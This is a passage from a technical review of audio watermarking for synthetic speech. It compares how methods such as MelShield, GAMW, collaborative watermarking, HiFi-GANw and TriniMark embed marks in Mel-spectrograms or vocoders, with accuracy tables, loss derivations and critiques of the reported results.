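|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 14.4 | 36.9 | 100% | 100% |
| 32 bits | 10.0 | 25.7 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 bits | 8.1 | 20.9 | 100% | 99.83% |
| 64 bits | 7.0 | 18.0 | 100% | 99.19% |
| 96 bits | 5.7 | 14.7 | 100% | 98.54% |
| 128 bits | 4.9 | 12.7 | 100% | 97.73% |
| 256 bits | 3.5 | 9.0 | 100% | 95.72% |
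| 512 bits | 2.5 | 6.3 | 99.65% | 93.07% |

In a clip of average length, interference alone would spoil fewer than one bit in a billion even at 512 bits, so it can't explain DiffWave's errors, which begin at 48 bits. A designer could also remove almost all of the interference, because 3,100 cells have room for 512 patterns whose products with one another add up to zero, like the two patterns in the four-cell example. The mask would disturb this slightly.

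Most of the errors must come from elsewhere, and the vocoder is the likeliest source. A stronger mark does nothing about interference between bits, because the interference grows with it. Yet Jin and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising with $\alpha$, most of all at large payloads. If $\sigma$ is the typical vocoder error in one cell, in the same units as $\alpha$, the ratio becomes

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{N}{L-1+L\,\sigma^2/\alpha^2}}$$

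For a 6.6-second clip, HiFi-GAN's 99.65% accuracy at 512 bits corresponds to an error about twice as strong as the mark, and DiffWave's 93.07% to an error about four times as strong. The DiffWave figure is only a rough average, since with the same error the formula predicts 99.8% at 128 bits, but the measured accuracy was 97.73%. A mixture of easy and difficult clips would produce such a gradual decline, because the difficult ones cause errors even at small payloads. These may well be the very short clips.

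An accuracy of 93% sounds poor for an identifier, but error correction can recover a shorter message from it. If the errors are independent and a share $p$ of the bits is wrong, the number of reliable bits is at most

$$L\,\big(1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)$$

For DiffWave's 512 bits, that is about 326 bits, or 49 per second. Clustered errors and practical codes would lower the number, but it would still be well above the 27 bits needed to number a large service's accounts.

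These results are for undistorted speech. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, AAC compression at 96, or a low-pass filter at 3,000 hertz, MelShield still recovered at least 99.9% of a 32-bit payload with both vocoders. The filter removes about a quarter of the marked bands, but enough cells remain to recover the payload. Noise reduced accuracy more. With noise 20 dB weaker than the speech, accuracy was 100% with HiFi-GAN and 95% with DiffWave. At 10 dB it fell to 78% with both, and at 5 dB to about 70%.

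HiFi-GAN's PESQ against the unmarked synthesis fell from 4.29 at 16 bits to 3.54 at 512. This is unexpected because $W$ has the same typical size at every payload, so at a fixed strength a longer payload should reduce accuracy but not sound quality. Jin and colleagues recommend a moderately higher strength for large payloads, which would explain the drop if they used one in the test, but they give only one strength for each vocoder.

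### The tenfold gap in strength

Jin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.025 for DiffWave and 0.25 for HiFi-GAN, and they attribute the difference to the vocoders' sensitivity to changes in the Mel-spectrogram. But the two vocoders normally take Mel values on different scales, so the tenfold difference in $\alpha$ does not by itself show that HiFi-GAN tolerates a mark ten times as strong. Comparing the settings requires converting them to decibels.

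For DiffWave, Wang (2022), in *Source code for speechbrain.lobes.models.DiffWave*, adapted a widely used implementation by the company LMNT. The code turns a Mel value $v$ into

$$\frac{(20\log_{10}v-20)+100}{100}$$

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If $v$ is a magnitude, this range covers 100 dB, so a strength of 0.025 is 2.5 dB. (If $v$ is an energy, it is half that.) Because $W$ has a typical size of 1, 2.5 dB is also the typical change in a cell before the mask reduces it. Roughly one cell in twenty changes by more than 5 dB.

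HiFi-GAN's input looks different. PyTorch's *Source code for torchaudio.prototype.pipelines.hifigan_pipeline* reproduces the original calculation, which takes the natural logarithm of each Mel value, with a floor of 0.00001, and does no further scaling. A strength of 0.25 on this scale is

$$0.25\times\frac{20}{\ln 10}\approx 2.2\ \text{dB}$$

On DiffWave's scale, the same strength of 0.25 would be 25 dB. The mark would then multiply or divide the magnitude in a typical cell by about 18. Speech changed that much could hardly score 4.12 on PESQ against the unmarked version, as MelShield did with 32 bits. Jin and colleagues also tried strengths of up to 0.4 with HiFi-GAN, which would be 40 dB on DiffWave's scale, and STOI stayed close to 0.98 over a wide range.

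The natural-logarithm reading is therefore much more plausible, although it doesn't fit everything in the paper. Jin and colleagues say all their Mel-spectrograms are scaled to between 0 and 1, but don't explain how they prepared them for HiFi-GAN. HiFi-GAN's logarithmic values are mostly negative, and clipping them at 0 would destroy the speech, so this version of MelShield must have used other limits or converted the values at some point. Only its code could settle this. If the reading is right, the two vocoders received marks of 2.5 and 2.2 dB, and the tenfold gap is a difference of units.

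Even a real gap would reveal little about the perceptual margin, because the margin depends on the sound that reaches the listener and $\alpha$ describes the vocoder's input. If a vocoder suppresses half of the pattern, the mark needs twice the strength to produce the same change in the speech. To measure the margin, researchers would have to find the difference in decibels between marked and unmarked outputs at which listeners begin to notice. This threshold would vary between a vowel, an "s" and a pause.

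Kirovski and Malvar typically used strengths between 0.5 and 2.5 dB, and at one example strength, trained listeners could not tell marked music from the original. MelShield's converted strengths are near the top of that range, and its pattern changes much faster. These strengths are also well above the half a decibel that masking seems to allow for a rapidly changing pattern in a vowel.

The comparison is less stark in practice because the mask reduces the mark's strength in some frames and the vocoder can't reproduce the pattern exactly. Each frame shares three quarters of its samples with the next, so part of the change in the input never reaches the speech. A listening test would be needed to tell whether the rest is audible.

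A 32-bit mark could probably be much weaker than the one Jin and colleagues used. They note that with 16 to 64 bits, accuracy is close to 100% even at small strengths. For HiFi-GAN's estimated error and a clip of average length, the formula above predicts that 32 bits could still be recovered almost perfectly at about a third of the strength they used, or 0.7 dB. That is close to the estimate for a vowel, though such a faint mark would tolerate less noise and compression. Jin and colleagues suggest choosing $\alpha$ in a similar way, by fixing a minimum PESQ and then taking the smallest strength that gives the required accuracy.

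### GAMW learns where to put the mark

GAMW needs no stored Mel-spectrogram, so its extractor has to separate the mark from speech it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues train it together with an encoder that adapts the mark to the speech. The encoder first represents each bit by a list of 80 numbers, one per Mel band, which reflects both the bit's value and its position in the payload. For every frame, an attention mechanism computes weights from the frame's content and adds up the bits' lists accordingly. The result is a raw pattern $S$ of the same shape as the Mel-spectrogram $M$. A small convolutional network then looks at $M$ and gives each cell a mask value, and the encoder computes

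$$M_w=M+\alpha\,(A_M\odot S)$$

where $A_M$ is the mask. The formula closely resembles MelShield's, but here training determines the pattern, the mask and the strength $\alpha$. The mask can also differ between bands in the same frame.

During training, the vocoder turns $M_w$ into speech, a program usually distorts that speech, and the extractor tries to read the payload. The extractor computes a new Mel-spectrogram from the audio, runs it through convolutional layers and gives a probability for every bit. Training does not alter the text-to-speech system or its vocoder. The encoder still learns how its changes to the Mel-spectrogram affect the vocoder's output, because the training program can calculate the effect of a small change.

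The training loss has one part for wrong bits and another for changes to the Mel-spectrogram. The first part is the average, over every bit of every clip in a training batch, of the penalty

$$-\big(1+10\,(1-a)\big)\,(1-q)^2\,\ln q$$

Here $q$ is the probability the extractor gives to the bit's correct value, and $a$ is the current accuracy for that position in the payload. The squared factor makes training concentrate on uncertain bits, since it is 0.25 when the extractor is guessing and 0.01 when $q$ is 90%. The weight $1+10\,(1-a)$ makes training concentrate on positions that often fail, so a position with 80% accuracy counts three times as much as a perfect one. With both additions, GAMW passed 99% accuracy overall and 95% on its worst bit after 700 training steps. Without the squared factor it needed 1,500 steps, and without the position weights 1,700.

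The second part is the mean squared difference between $M_w$ and $M$, with a weight of 0.2. It contains no model of hearing, so a 1 dB change adds the same penalty in a pause, where a listener might notice it, as in a loud "s", where it would probably go unheard. The mask can vary with the speech, but nothing in the loss directly trains it to put larger changes where listeners are less likely to hear them.

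### GAMW's results

On GLM-TTS, GAMW's marked speech scored 4.30 on PESQ with a 16-bit payload and 4.07 with a 100-bit payload, almost the same as the 4.30 and 4.06 it scored on CosyVoice2. With 100 bits, the extractor recovered 99.0% of the payload from undistorted GLM-TTS speech, slightly less than on CosyVoice2.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the 16-bit version with 15 distortions, including noise, filters, compression, echo and a change of speed. Average accuracy was 98.5% on CosyVoice2 and 98.2% on GLM-TTS. The lowest result on CosyVoice2 was 95.8%, after a high-pass filter. The extractor also recovered more than 97% of the bits after MP3 compression, Opus compression and coarse rounding of the samples, though none of these is listed as a training distortion. Combining two or three distortions lowered average accuracy on CosyVoice2 to 91.5%.

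At an average accuracy of 98.5%, the extractor still reads the wrong identifier from many clips. If the errors are independent, it would read all 16 bits correctly in about 81% of the distorted CosyVoice2 clips. With a 32-bit payload, average accuracy was 96.2%, and the extractor would read the whole payload correctly in only about 46% of the clips. Errors probably cluster in difficult clips, so the true shares may be higher. But a service that needs 27 bits per account would have to add error correction, which would take up part of the payload.

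GAMW and MelShield differ most under noise. With noise 10 dB weaker than the speech, GAMW recovered 98.4% of its bits on CosyVoice2, while MelShield recovered 78% even with the clean Mel-spectrogram for comparison. The tests used different payloads, speech and vocoders, so the gap doesn't measure the methods alone. One likely cause is that MelShield's extractor adds up the cells in a frame without discounting noisy ones, whereas a trained extractor can be trained to ignore them. If the noise in a quiet cell is 20 dB stronger than the speech there, it raises the Mel value by 20 dB, about eight times the strength of the mark. A simple cap on large differences might help MelShield considerably.

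The comparison with post-hoc methods needs some caution. The best of them, Timbre, averaged 89.3% over the 15 distortions on CosyVoice2 with a 10-bit payload. SilentCipher averaged 27.4%, and only 16.7% under strong noise. Random guessing would give 50%, so SilentCipher's scores can't be ordinary bit accuracy on a random payload. Perhaps the software returned no message and the evaluation counted every bit as wrong. AudioSeal's 32.5% after high-pass filtering is also too low to be ordinary bit accuracy. GAMW's lead over Timbre is less doubtful, although Zhang and colleagues trained GAMW on many of the distortions they later tested.

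### Mel-spectrogram or waveform

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a version that marks the finished waveform. Both carried 16 bits on CosyVoice2.

| Where the mark goes | PESQ | ViSQOL | Accuracy, undistorted | Accuracy, 15 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-spectrogram | 4.29 | 4.97 | 99.99% | 97.95% |
| Waveform | 2.19 | 3.89 | 99.91% | 90.48% |

The waveform version did worse on every measure, including both quality and durability. But Zhang and colleagues designed that version themselves, with a different encoder, a different extractor and a loss that penalises the average difference between samples. That loss ignores frequency, even though a modest waveform error can be very audible in a quiet band.

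Other waveform methods in the same paper score much better on this measure. AudioSeal, also with 16 bits, scored 4.37 on CosyVoice2, slightly above GAMW, and WavMark scored 4.30 with 32 bits. The experiment therefore shows only that one waveform design was poor, not that waveform marks are worse in general. A more informative comparison would adjust the strength of both versions to give the same PESQ, then compare their accuracy.

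Marking the Mel-spectrogram probably offers some advantage, because a vocoder trained on speech tends to turn small changes in its input into changes that still sound like speech. A waveform encoder has to learn to do this, and AudioSeal's encoder evidently learned something similar.

### What GAMW leaves open

GAMW lacks a listening test and has to be trained again for each system. Zhang and colleagues trained it separately for CosyVoice2 and GLM-TTS, for 50 passes through the data on eight graphics cards. They did not test whether an encoder trained for one system works with the other. MelShield can move to a new vocoder with little more than a new strength setting, but unlike GAMW, it needs a reference to extract the watermark. Neither method applies to systems that generate speech without a Mel-spectrogram.

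GAMW has no secret key, so anyone who obtains the trained encoder can put any payload into speech from the same system. Zhang and colleagues have not tested GAMW against forgery, overwriting, or distortions designed to defeat the extractor.

The extractor also returns 16 bits for every recording, including recordings of real people. If a service had assigned all 65,536 payloads to customers, any unmarked recording would appear to come from one of them. The service could leave most payloads unused and treat them as meaning no mark is present. Even with only 66 customers, about one unmarked recording in a thousand would still match a customer, provided the extractor's output for unmarked speech is random.

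### Marking while the Mel-spectrogram takes shape

MelShield and GAMW mark the Mel-spectrogram after it is complete. In systems that generate it by diffusion, the mark can be added earlier. *Smark* (Zhang, Li and Gu, 2025) tested this with GradTTS, which starts from noise and refines it step by step into a Mel-spectrogram for HiFi-GAN. At one chosen step, Smark uses a wavelet transform to split the unfinished Mel-spectrogram into a coarse version and three sets of fine detail. It marks only the coarse version, recombines the parts and runs the remaining steps.

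In the simplest wavelet transform, each value of the coarse picture is half the sum of a block of four cells, two bands wide and two frames long. Adding 2 to the coarse value raises all four cells by 1. The mark therefore varies more slowly than MelShield's, and neighbouring frames are less likely to be inconsistent when the vocoder turns them into sound. The later diffusion steps could remove the mark as leftover noise, so Zhang, Li and Gu train the speech model together with the embedder and extractor, which means Smark lacks the main convenience of a frozen system.

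With 100 bits on LJSpeech, Smark scored 4.55 on PESQ and recovered every bit. That would be considerably better than GAMW's 4.06 at the same payload, but other numbers in the paper make the score hard to rely on. After a distortion described as 20% Gaussian noise, Smark's PESQ was still 4.54, whereas in Jin and colleagues' tests, noise 20 dB weaker than the speech lowered PESQ to about 1.4 for every method. Smark's scores probably don't measure the distorted speech against a clean reference, and unless we know what was compared, we can't tell how much of the 4.55 reflects an inaudible mark.

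The payload results raise similar doubts. Zhang, Li and Gu increased the payload from 50 to 5,000 bits and found almost no loss of quality and accuracy of at least 99%. In an average LJSpeech clip, 5,000 bits would be about 760 bits per second, fifteen times the 49 reliable bits per second estimated for MelShield with DiffWave. Joint training may well allow a larger payload, because the speech model can learn to produce Mel-spectrograms that carry the mark easily. Repeating the experiment with a stated reference, a new random payload for every clip and a listening test would show how much larger the payload can be.

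## Training the vocoder to mark its own output

Developers can train the vocoder to produce marked speech on its own, so that there is no separate marking step to skip, as there is with MelShield or GAMW. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) developed an early version of this idea in *Attributable Watermarking of Speech Generative Models*. They made separate speech models for end users, each with its own watermark, so that a classifier could trace a clip to the model that produced it. When they tested attacks meant to remove the mark, they found a trade-off between reliable attribution and sound quality. One model per user may suit a developer who licenses a few copies, but a service with a hundred million accounts could hardly train and store that many vocoders.

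### A vocoder that helps its detector

Juvela and Wang set a simpler goal, a zero-bit mark that separates generated speech from human recordings. They kept HiFi-GAN's discriminators, which the generator learns to fool, and added a network called the collaborator, which learns to recognise generated speech. They trained the generator to make its output easier for the collaborator to recognise, and they call the method collaborative watermarking.

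If $C$ is the collaborator's output, $x$ a recording and $G(s)$ the speech generated from its Mel-spectrogram $s$, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C=\mathbb{E}\big[(C(x)-1)^2+C(G(s))^2\big]$$

The collaborator's loss is smallest when it outputs 1 for every recording and 0 for all generated speech. Training adjusts both the collaborator and the generator to reduce this loss, while HiFi-GAN's usual losses still apply to the generator. Generated speech should therefore score close to 1 with the discriminators and close to 0 with the collaborator.

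These aims would clash if the two kinds of network responded to the same features. Suppose a discriminator and the collaborator both gave a generated clip the score $d$. The generator's penalty would be $(d-1)^2+d^2$, which is smallest at $d=0.5$, so the best compromise would be speech that neither network could classify. The method therefore needs a mark that the collaborator can detect but the discriminators cannot.

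One possibility is that evidence of the mark accumulates over a clip. HiFi-GAN's discriminators score many short stretches of the waveform separately, while the collaborator gives a single score to its whole input. If a faint mark shifted the mean score of a stretch by 0.3 standard deviations, and scores were normally distributed, a detector that received only one stretch would have an equal error rate of 44%, close to guessing. Averaging over 100 independent stretches would reduce this to 7%.

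Juvela and Wang also trained control systems to measure what the cooperation adds. In these, the extra detector is an observer, with the same design and loss as a collaborator. Its loss does not influence the generator, so the observer can only learn to recognise flaws that the vocoder would produce anyway.

The two detector designs came from ASVspoof 2021, a competition in detecting fake speech. LFCC-LCNN summarises the spectrum of each short frame up to 4,000 hertz and discards the phase. RawNet2 works on the waveform, so it can also use phase. Both take 16,000 samples per second, so neither can use frequencies above 8,000 hertz. The recordings came from VCTK, a multi-speaker collection, and the test speakers did not appear in the training data.

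### Error rates and their exceptions

The table gives equal error rates in per cent. "Stretched" speech has a speed change of up to 10%, which also shifts its pitch. The noise is 10 dB weaker than the speech. Systems in the rows marked "with distortions" were trained with such stretching and noise.

| Detector | Clean | Stretched | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC-LCNN, observer | 3.46 | 5.13 | 37.87 | 46.20 |
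| LFCC-LCNN, collaborator | 1.61 | 2.95 | 34.66 | 42.90 |
| LFCC-LCNN, observer, with distortions | 3.73 | 4.24 | 27.72 | 41.35 |
| LFCC-LCNN, collaborator, with distortions | 1.05 | 1.38 | 15.25 | 34.94 |
| RawNet2, observer | 0.34 | 17.86 | 35.35 | 49.65 |
| RawNet2, collaborator | 0.12 | 43.25 | 44.33 | 48.62 |
| RawNet2, observer, with distortions | 3.72 | 4.87 | 13.31 | 46.48 |
| RawNet2, collaborator, with distortions | 1.36 | 2.33 | 4.03 | 54.10 |

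On clean speech, cooperation cut errors by more than half with both detectors. The difference between 1.61% and 0.12% matters when synthetic speech is rare. On a platform where one clip in a hundred is synthetic, only 38% of the clips flagged by a detector with a 1.61% error rate would be synthetic, and the rest would be human recordings. With a 0.12% error rate, 89% of the flagged clips would be synthetic.

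Juvela and Wang write that collaborative training consistently beats observer training, but their results include exceptions. Without distortions in training, RawNet2 trained collaboratively had an error rate of 43.25% on stretched speech, compared with 17.86% when trained as an observer, and it also did worse under noise. LFCC-LCNN lost little accuracy when the speech was stretched. A likely explanation is that RawNet2 could detect fine details of the waveform, so the generator put its mark there, and a small change in speed destroyed it. This fits the concern that details left free by the Mel-spectrogram are easily lost.

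Including the distortions in training largely solved the problem for one distortion at a time. RawNet2's collaborator then had error rates of 2.33% on stretched speech and 4.03% on noisy speech, both much lower than its observer's, but its error rate on clean speech rose from 0.12% to 1.36%.

No system worked well when stretching and noise were combined. The best error rate was 34.94%, and the RawNet2 collaborator did slightly worse than chance, although it handled each distortion well on its own. Juvela and Wang report this failure without explaining it. The failure limits the method's practical use because people who replay or edit a clip often distort it in more than one way.

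Training the generator to make its speech easier to detect also worked to some extent with existing detectors that had not been trained on HiFi-GAN's speech. Before this training, the pre-trained LFCC-LCNN and RawNet2 performed close to chance on clean speech. The training lowered their error rates to 17.73% and 10.64%, respectively. Training the generator and detector together gave much better results, probably because the detector can then adapt to whatever mark is easiest for the generator to produce.

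All these tests compared generated speech with human recordings. They did not include unmarked HiFi-GAN speech or speech from other vocoders, so they can't show whether the collaborator recognises the mark or HiFi-GAN's flaws in general. This may not matter for detecting synthetic speech, but a positive result would be poor evidence that a particular company's vocoder made the clip.

### What the ratings can rule out

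Juvela and Wang asked people to rate the naturalness of 50 sentences from 1 to 5. After screening, they had 3,884 ratings from 35 listeners, or about 350 for each version of the speech. Human recordings averaged 4.13 and unmarked HiFi-GAN 3.54. The eight marked versions averaged between 3.38 and 3.67, and none differed significantly from unmarked HiFi-GAN.

This result rules out a large loss of quality but not a small one. The version trained with LFCC-LCNN as its collaborator and without distortions averaged 3.38, which is 0.16 below the unmarked vocoder's 3.54. Assuming the ratings are independent, combining the two published confidence intervals puts the true difference between a loss of 0.37 and a gain of 0.05. The eight marked versions averaged 3.53, almost the same as the unmarked vocoder. By the same method, their average loss is unlikely to exceed 0.15.

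As in any rating test, listeners may also have missed a mark that they would hear in a direct comparison. A more specific problem is that Juvela and Wang trained each system for only about 110,000 steps, while Kong and colleagues trained the original HiFi-GAN for 2.5 million. The short training probably explains why the unmarked vocoder scored 0.59 below the recordings, compared with only 0.09 in the original HiFi-GAN test. Flaws this noticeable could have hidden a mark that listeners would hear in speech from a fully trained vocoder.

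The mark also has no payload, which makes it much easier to embed than one that encodes a user's number. The test therefore does not measure how much a payload would lower the ratings.

### Training through a codec

Juvela and Wang (2024), in *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis*, tested whether the mark could survive audio compression. They started with a fully trained HiFi-GAN and trained it for another 40,000 steps, which addresses the main weakness of their first study. They also replaced the two detectors with a newer one, AASIST.

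Codecs such as MP3 are an obstacle because they round values. To train the generator, the program has to calculate how a small change in the speech would affect the detector's score. But a small change often disappears in rounding, so the calculated effect is zero or undefined. Juvela and Wang avoided this by giving the detector

$$\tilde{x}=\hat{x}+x-\lfloor x\rfloor$$

Here $x$ is the generated speech, $\hat{x}$ is the same speech after compression, and $\lfloor x\rfloor$ is a copy of $x$ that the program treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so the detector receives the compressed speech. But when the program calculates the effect of a change, only the middle term can vary, so it treats the change as if the codec had passed it on intact.

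Human recordings went through the codec too, so the detector couldn't simply learn to recognise compression. Some systems were trained with MP3 and Opus, and others with DAC, a neural codec, at 8 kilobits per second. The tests also included Vorbis, which no system was trained on. The table gives equal error rates in per cent on uncompressed speech and on all test conditions pooled.

| Codec in training | Observer, uncompressed | Collaborator, uncompressed | Observer, pooled | Collaborator, pooled |
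|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 0.29 | 28.57 | 16.38 |
| DAC, 8 kbit/s | 2.75 | 0.00 | 19.07 | 9.12 |
| MP3 and Opus, 16 kbit/s | 33.16 | 3.66 | 33.87 | 4.20 |
| MP3 and Opus, 32 kbit/s | 9.39 | 14.95 | 21.53 | 17.81 |
| MP3 and Opus, 64 kbit/s | 3.43 | 0.17 | 24.76 | 31.79 |
| MP3 and Opus, 128 kbit/s | 1.28 | 0.85 | 26.35 | 13.81 |
| MP3 and Opus, all four rates | 3.91 | 4.44 | 20.76 | 6.43 |

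Even without a codec in training, the collaborator's error rate stayed below 0.8% after MP3 or Opus compression at 64 or 128 kilobits per second, but it rose to 48% after MP3 compression at 16 kilobits per second. Training at 16 kilobits per second reduced this to 4.82% and gave the lowest pooled error rate, 4.20%. The observer trained at the same rate still had an error rate of 33.87%, so the generator's contribution accounted for most of the difference.

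But that robustness reduced speech quality. In a listening test with 20 people and 2,500 ratings, the system trained at 16 kilobits per second sounded worst, and training on all four rates gave a similar result. Speech from systems trained at 64 or 128 kilobits was rated about as highly as speech from the collaborator trained without a codec.

This pattern supports part of the argument for a narrow margin. Painter and Spanias say compression can be inaudible at about 2 bits per sample, or about 44 kilobits per second for speech with 22,050 samples per second. Codecs at 64 and 128 kilobits per second are above that rate and can keep some inaudible detail, including a faint mark. At 16 kilobits per second, a codec has to discard details that people can hear, so a mark that survives is likely to be audible too.

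DAC is a partial exception. Training with it reduced quality only slightly, even though its bitrate was just 8 kilobits per second, and the error rate after MP3 compression at 16 kilobits per second fell to 6.82%. This may be because DAC is itself a neural network, so the program could calculate more accurately which changes the codec would preserve. The generator received no such guidance with MP3 and Opus. However, error rates were still about 30% after the strongest Opus and Vorbis compression.

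Some results were erratic. The collaborator trained at 64 kilobits per second had an error rate of 90% on Opus at 16 kilobits. A rate that far above 50% means the detector systematically scored generated speech as more human than the recordings. Juvela and Wang report that collaborative training was unstable at higher learning rates, and they used a learning rate ten times lower for collaborators than for observers. Repeating each training run would show how much of the variation between bitrates is due to chance.

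A model can also learn a zero-bit mark without a detector in its training. Liu and colleagues describe a method by San Roman and colleagues that marks the training recordings with AudioSeal and then trains an audio model on them, so the model learns to reproduce the mark in its output.

### HiFi-GANw and RIWF

For a clip to be traceable to a licence or a user, the vocoder has to embed a payload in it. The method for this in *HiFi-GANw* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has two stages. The first trains an embedder and an extractor on existing speech, with simulated distortions between them. The second retrains HiFi-GAN, guided by the extractor, to produce speech from which the extractor can read the payload. *Efficient Speech Watermarking for Speech Synthesis via Progressive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the second stage as joint optimisation of speech quality and watermark extraction.

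Starting with a trained extractor gives the vocoder a definite target, because the extractor already responds to certain patterns in speech. In collaborative watermarking, the generator and detector must learn a shared pattern during training.

RIWF, a method by Feng and colleagues, also starts with a preparatory stage. According to Liu and colleagues, it trains a mask to find convolution kernels, small groups of the vocoder's weights, that can carry a watermark. It then trains the mark into those weights and normalises them to protect the speech quality. Altering fewer weights doesn't necessarily change the sound less, because the vocoder applies each kernel throughout the clip, and altering even one can affect all of the speech.

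The VocBulwark paper by Liu and colleagues gives results for both methods on one-second clips. PESQ is measured against the recording.

| System | Payload | PESQ | STOI | DNSMOS | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN, unmarked | – | 3.66 | 0.978 | 3.35 | – |
| HiFi-GANw | 20 bits | 2.59 | 0.941 | 2.87 | 98.9% |
| DiffWave, unmarked | – | 3.51 | 0.966 | 3.13 | – |
| RIWF | 16 bits | 2.43 | 0.955 | 3.10 | 98.5% |

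Both methods lost about 1.1 points on PESQ. For HiFi-GANw, even the coarse DNSMOS fell by almost half a point, which suggests that listeners would hear the damage. RIWF's DNSMOS barely changed, so its PESQ loss is harder to interpret without a listening test.

These figures come from a paper that presents a competing method. In the THRIVE paper, Liu and colleagues found much lower bit accuracy on undistorted speech, 85.7% for HiFi-GANw and 92.1% for RIWF. If errors are independent, all 20 of HiFi-GANw's bits would be correct in about 81% of clips at 98.9% accuracy, but in only about 5% at 85.7%. The gap suggests different implementations or test conditions, so neither paper is firm evidence of what HiFi-GANw can achieve.

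In the VocBulwark tests, HiFi-GANw's accuracy was 98.7% after MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second and 80% with noise 10 dB weaker than the speech. After a 10% change in length, HiFi-GANw did no better than guessing, and RIWF recovered about 59% of its bits. The system trained with RawNet2 failed on stretched speech in much the same way when its training lacked distortions, so marks learned by retraining seem vulnerable to changes in length unless the training specifically addresses them.

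*P2Mark* (2025) combines HiFi-GAN's generator and discriminators with a watermark encoder and decoder. It applies the same approach to the decoder of HiFi-Codec, a neural audio codec, which extends this kind of watermarking beyond vocoders that use Mel-spectrograms.

### Why more bits put the losses in conflict

An extraction loss rewards the vocoder for changing its speech in ways that an extractor can read, while the quality losses reward it for staying close to the original. A simplified model shows why this conflict is difficult at the start of training. Let the vocoder represent one bit by a pattern of strength $a$, and let $\kappa$ describe how strongly the extractor responds to that pattern. If the quality loss grows in proportion to $a$ with weight $\lambda$, the total loss is

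$$\lambda a+\ln\big(1+e^{-\kappa a}\big)$$

The second term is the usual penalty for uncertain or wrong bits. At $a=0$, the slope of the total is $\lambda-\kappa/2$. Training strengthens the pattern only if this slope is negative, which requires $\kappa>2\lambda$.

An untrained extractor doesn't respond to the pattern, so $\kappa$ is about zero and the quality loss prevents the pattern from forming. But without a pattern in the speech, the extractor has nothing to learn from. Designers can avoid this by training the extractor beforehand, as in HiFi-GANw, or by giving the quality loss a low weight at first.

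The conflict continues after training has begun, because every bit needs its own pattern. If the patterns are unrelated, their energies add up, and the energy of the whole mark is proportional to

$$E=L\,a^2$$

Each bit keeps the same accuracy only if $a$ stays the same, so a 100-bit mark needs five times the energy of a 20-bit mark, or 7 dB more.

A zero-bit mark needs about as much energy as four bits of a longer mark. Its detector has to distinguish a pattern from its absence, which is half as large a difference as between a pattern and its opposite, the two values of a bit, so the pattern needs twice the amplitude. By this estimate, a 20-bit mark is 7 dB stronger than an equally reliable zero-bit mark, and a 100-bit mark is 14 dB stronger. If the zero-bit mark is noise 30 dB weaker than the harmonics of a vowel, it is below the limit of about 24 dB. The 20-bit mark would then be 23 dB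 weaker than the harmonics, right at the limit, and the 100-bit mark would be only 16 dB weaker and probably audible.

This may partly explain why collaborative watermarking caused no measurable loss in ratings while HiFi-GANw lost more than a point on PESQ. But payload can't explain all of it, because VocBulwark, which adds modules to a frozen vocoder, embeds 100 bits per second on HiFi-GAN and still has a higher PESQ (2.88) than HiFi-GANw has with 20 bits (2.59). How a vocoder learns the mark can therefore matter more than a fivefold difference in payload.

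Liu and colleagues argue that changing a vocoder's weights inevitably damages its speech. Collaborative watermarking is a counterexample, since Juvela and Wang trained all of HiFi-GAN's weights and found no significant loss in ratings. The claim is more plausible for large payloads, which require bigger changes to the weights that produce the speech.

### TriniMark and diffusion vocoders

In *TriniMark*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrain the diffusion vocoders DiffWave, PriorGrad and WaveGrad. They first train an encoder to insert a message into a waveform and a decoder to recover it after distortions. Each batch of training clips gets a new random message, so the networks learn to handle any message. Training initially minimises only the extraction loss. Once that loss falls below a threshold, training also penalises differences in the Mel-spectrogram and in the magnitudes of the full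 spectrogram.

The second stage retrains the vocoder. Diffusion vocoders usually learn by predicting noise, but Li and colleagues argue that this objective suits watermarking poorly, because the vocoder learns the mark slowly and too much emphasis on noise prediction can harm the speech. They therefore run the complete generation process during training and compare the finished speech with a recording, a method they call waveform-guided fine-tuning. The first-stage decoder reads the message from the same finished speech. As before, the extraction loss comes first and the quality losses follow.

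The quality losses compare only Mel values and spectrogram magnitudes, not individual waveform samples, so the vocoder can place part of the mark in the phase without a direct penalty.

The table gives results for one-second clips from LJSpeech. The first PESQ column uses the recording as the reference, and the other two use the unmarked synthesis.

| Vocoder | PESQ, unmarked | PESQ, 100 bits | Accuracy, 100 bits | PESQ, 500 bits | Accuracy, 500 bits |
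|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffWave | 3.51 | 3.13 | 98.4% | 2.12 | 80.3% |
| PriorGrad | 3.89 | 2.19 | 98.1% | 2.60 | 88.6% |
| WaveGrad | 2.23 | 2.09 | 98.2% | 1.94 | 82.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the mark does little damage compared with the vocoder's own errors. Their strongest evidence is Mel-cepstral distance, although this measure ignores phase. With DiffWave on the multi-speaker LibriSpeech dataset, the distance was 15.2 between the unmarked speech and the recordings but only 1.1 between the marked and unmarked speech. On LJSpeech, marking lowered PESQ against the recording by 0.4 points for DiffWave and by 1.7 for PriorGrad. The scores against the unmarked synthesis also include random variation between runs, and the paper does not compare two unmarked versions to show how large that variation is.

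With DiffWave, a larger payload reduced quality and accuracy. If the errors are independent, the error-correction limit used earlier for MelShield allows about 88 reliable bits from the 100-bit mark and about 142 from the 500-bit mark. Embedding five times as many bits therefore yields only 1.6 times as many reliable bits and lowers PESQ by one point. PriorGrad's PESQ rose with the larger payload, which suggests that differences between training runs also have a considerable effect.

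TriniMark's accuracy with DiffWave was 98.1% after stretching by a factor of two, but the test probably stretched the clip and then reversed the change, which is much easier for a watermark to survive than a lasting change of speed. The stretched speech had an STOI of 0.9999. STOI compares two recordings frame by frame, so such a score is possible only if the speech had returned to its original length before the measurement.

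Li and colleagues say that a service can assign a different message to each user at synthesis, but it is unclear how this would work for new text. During training, the encoder puts the message into a recording, and the program multiplies the vocoder's unfinished waveform by this marked recording. No recording exists for a sentence that nobody has spoken, and the equations show no other way for the message to enter the vocoder.

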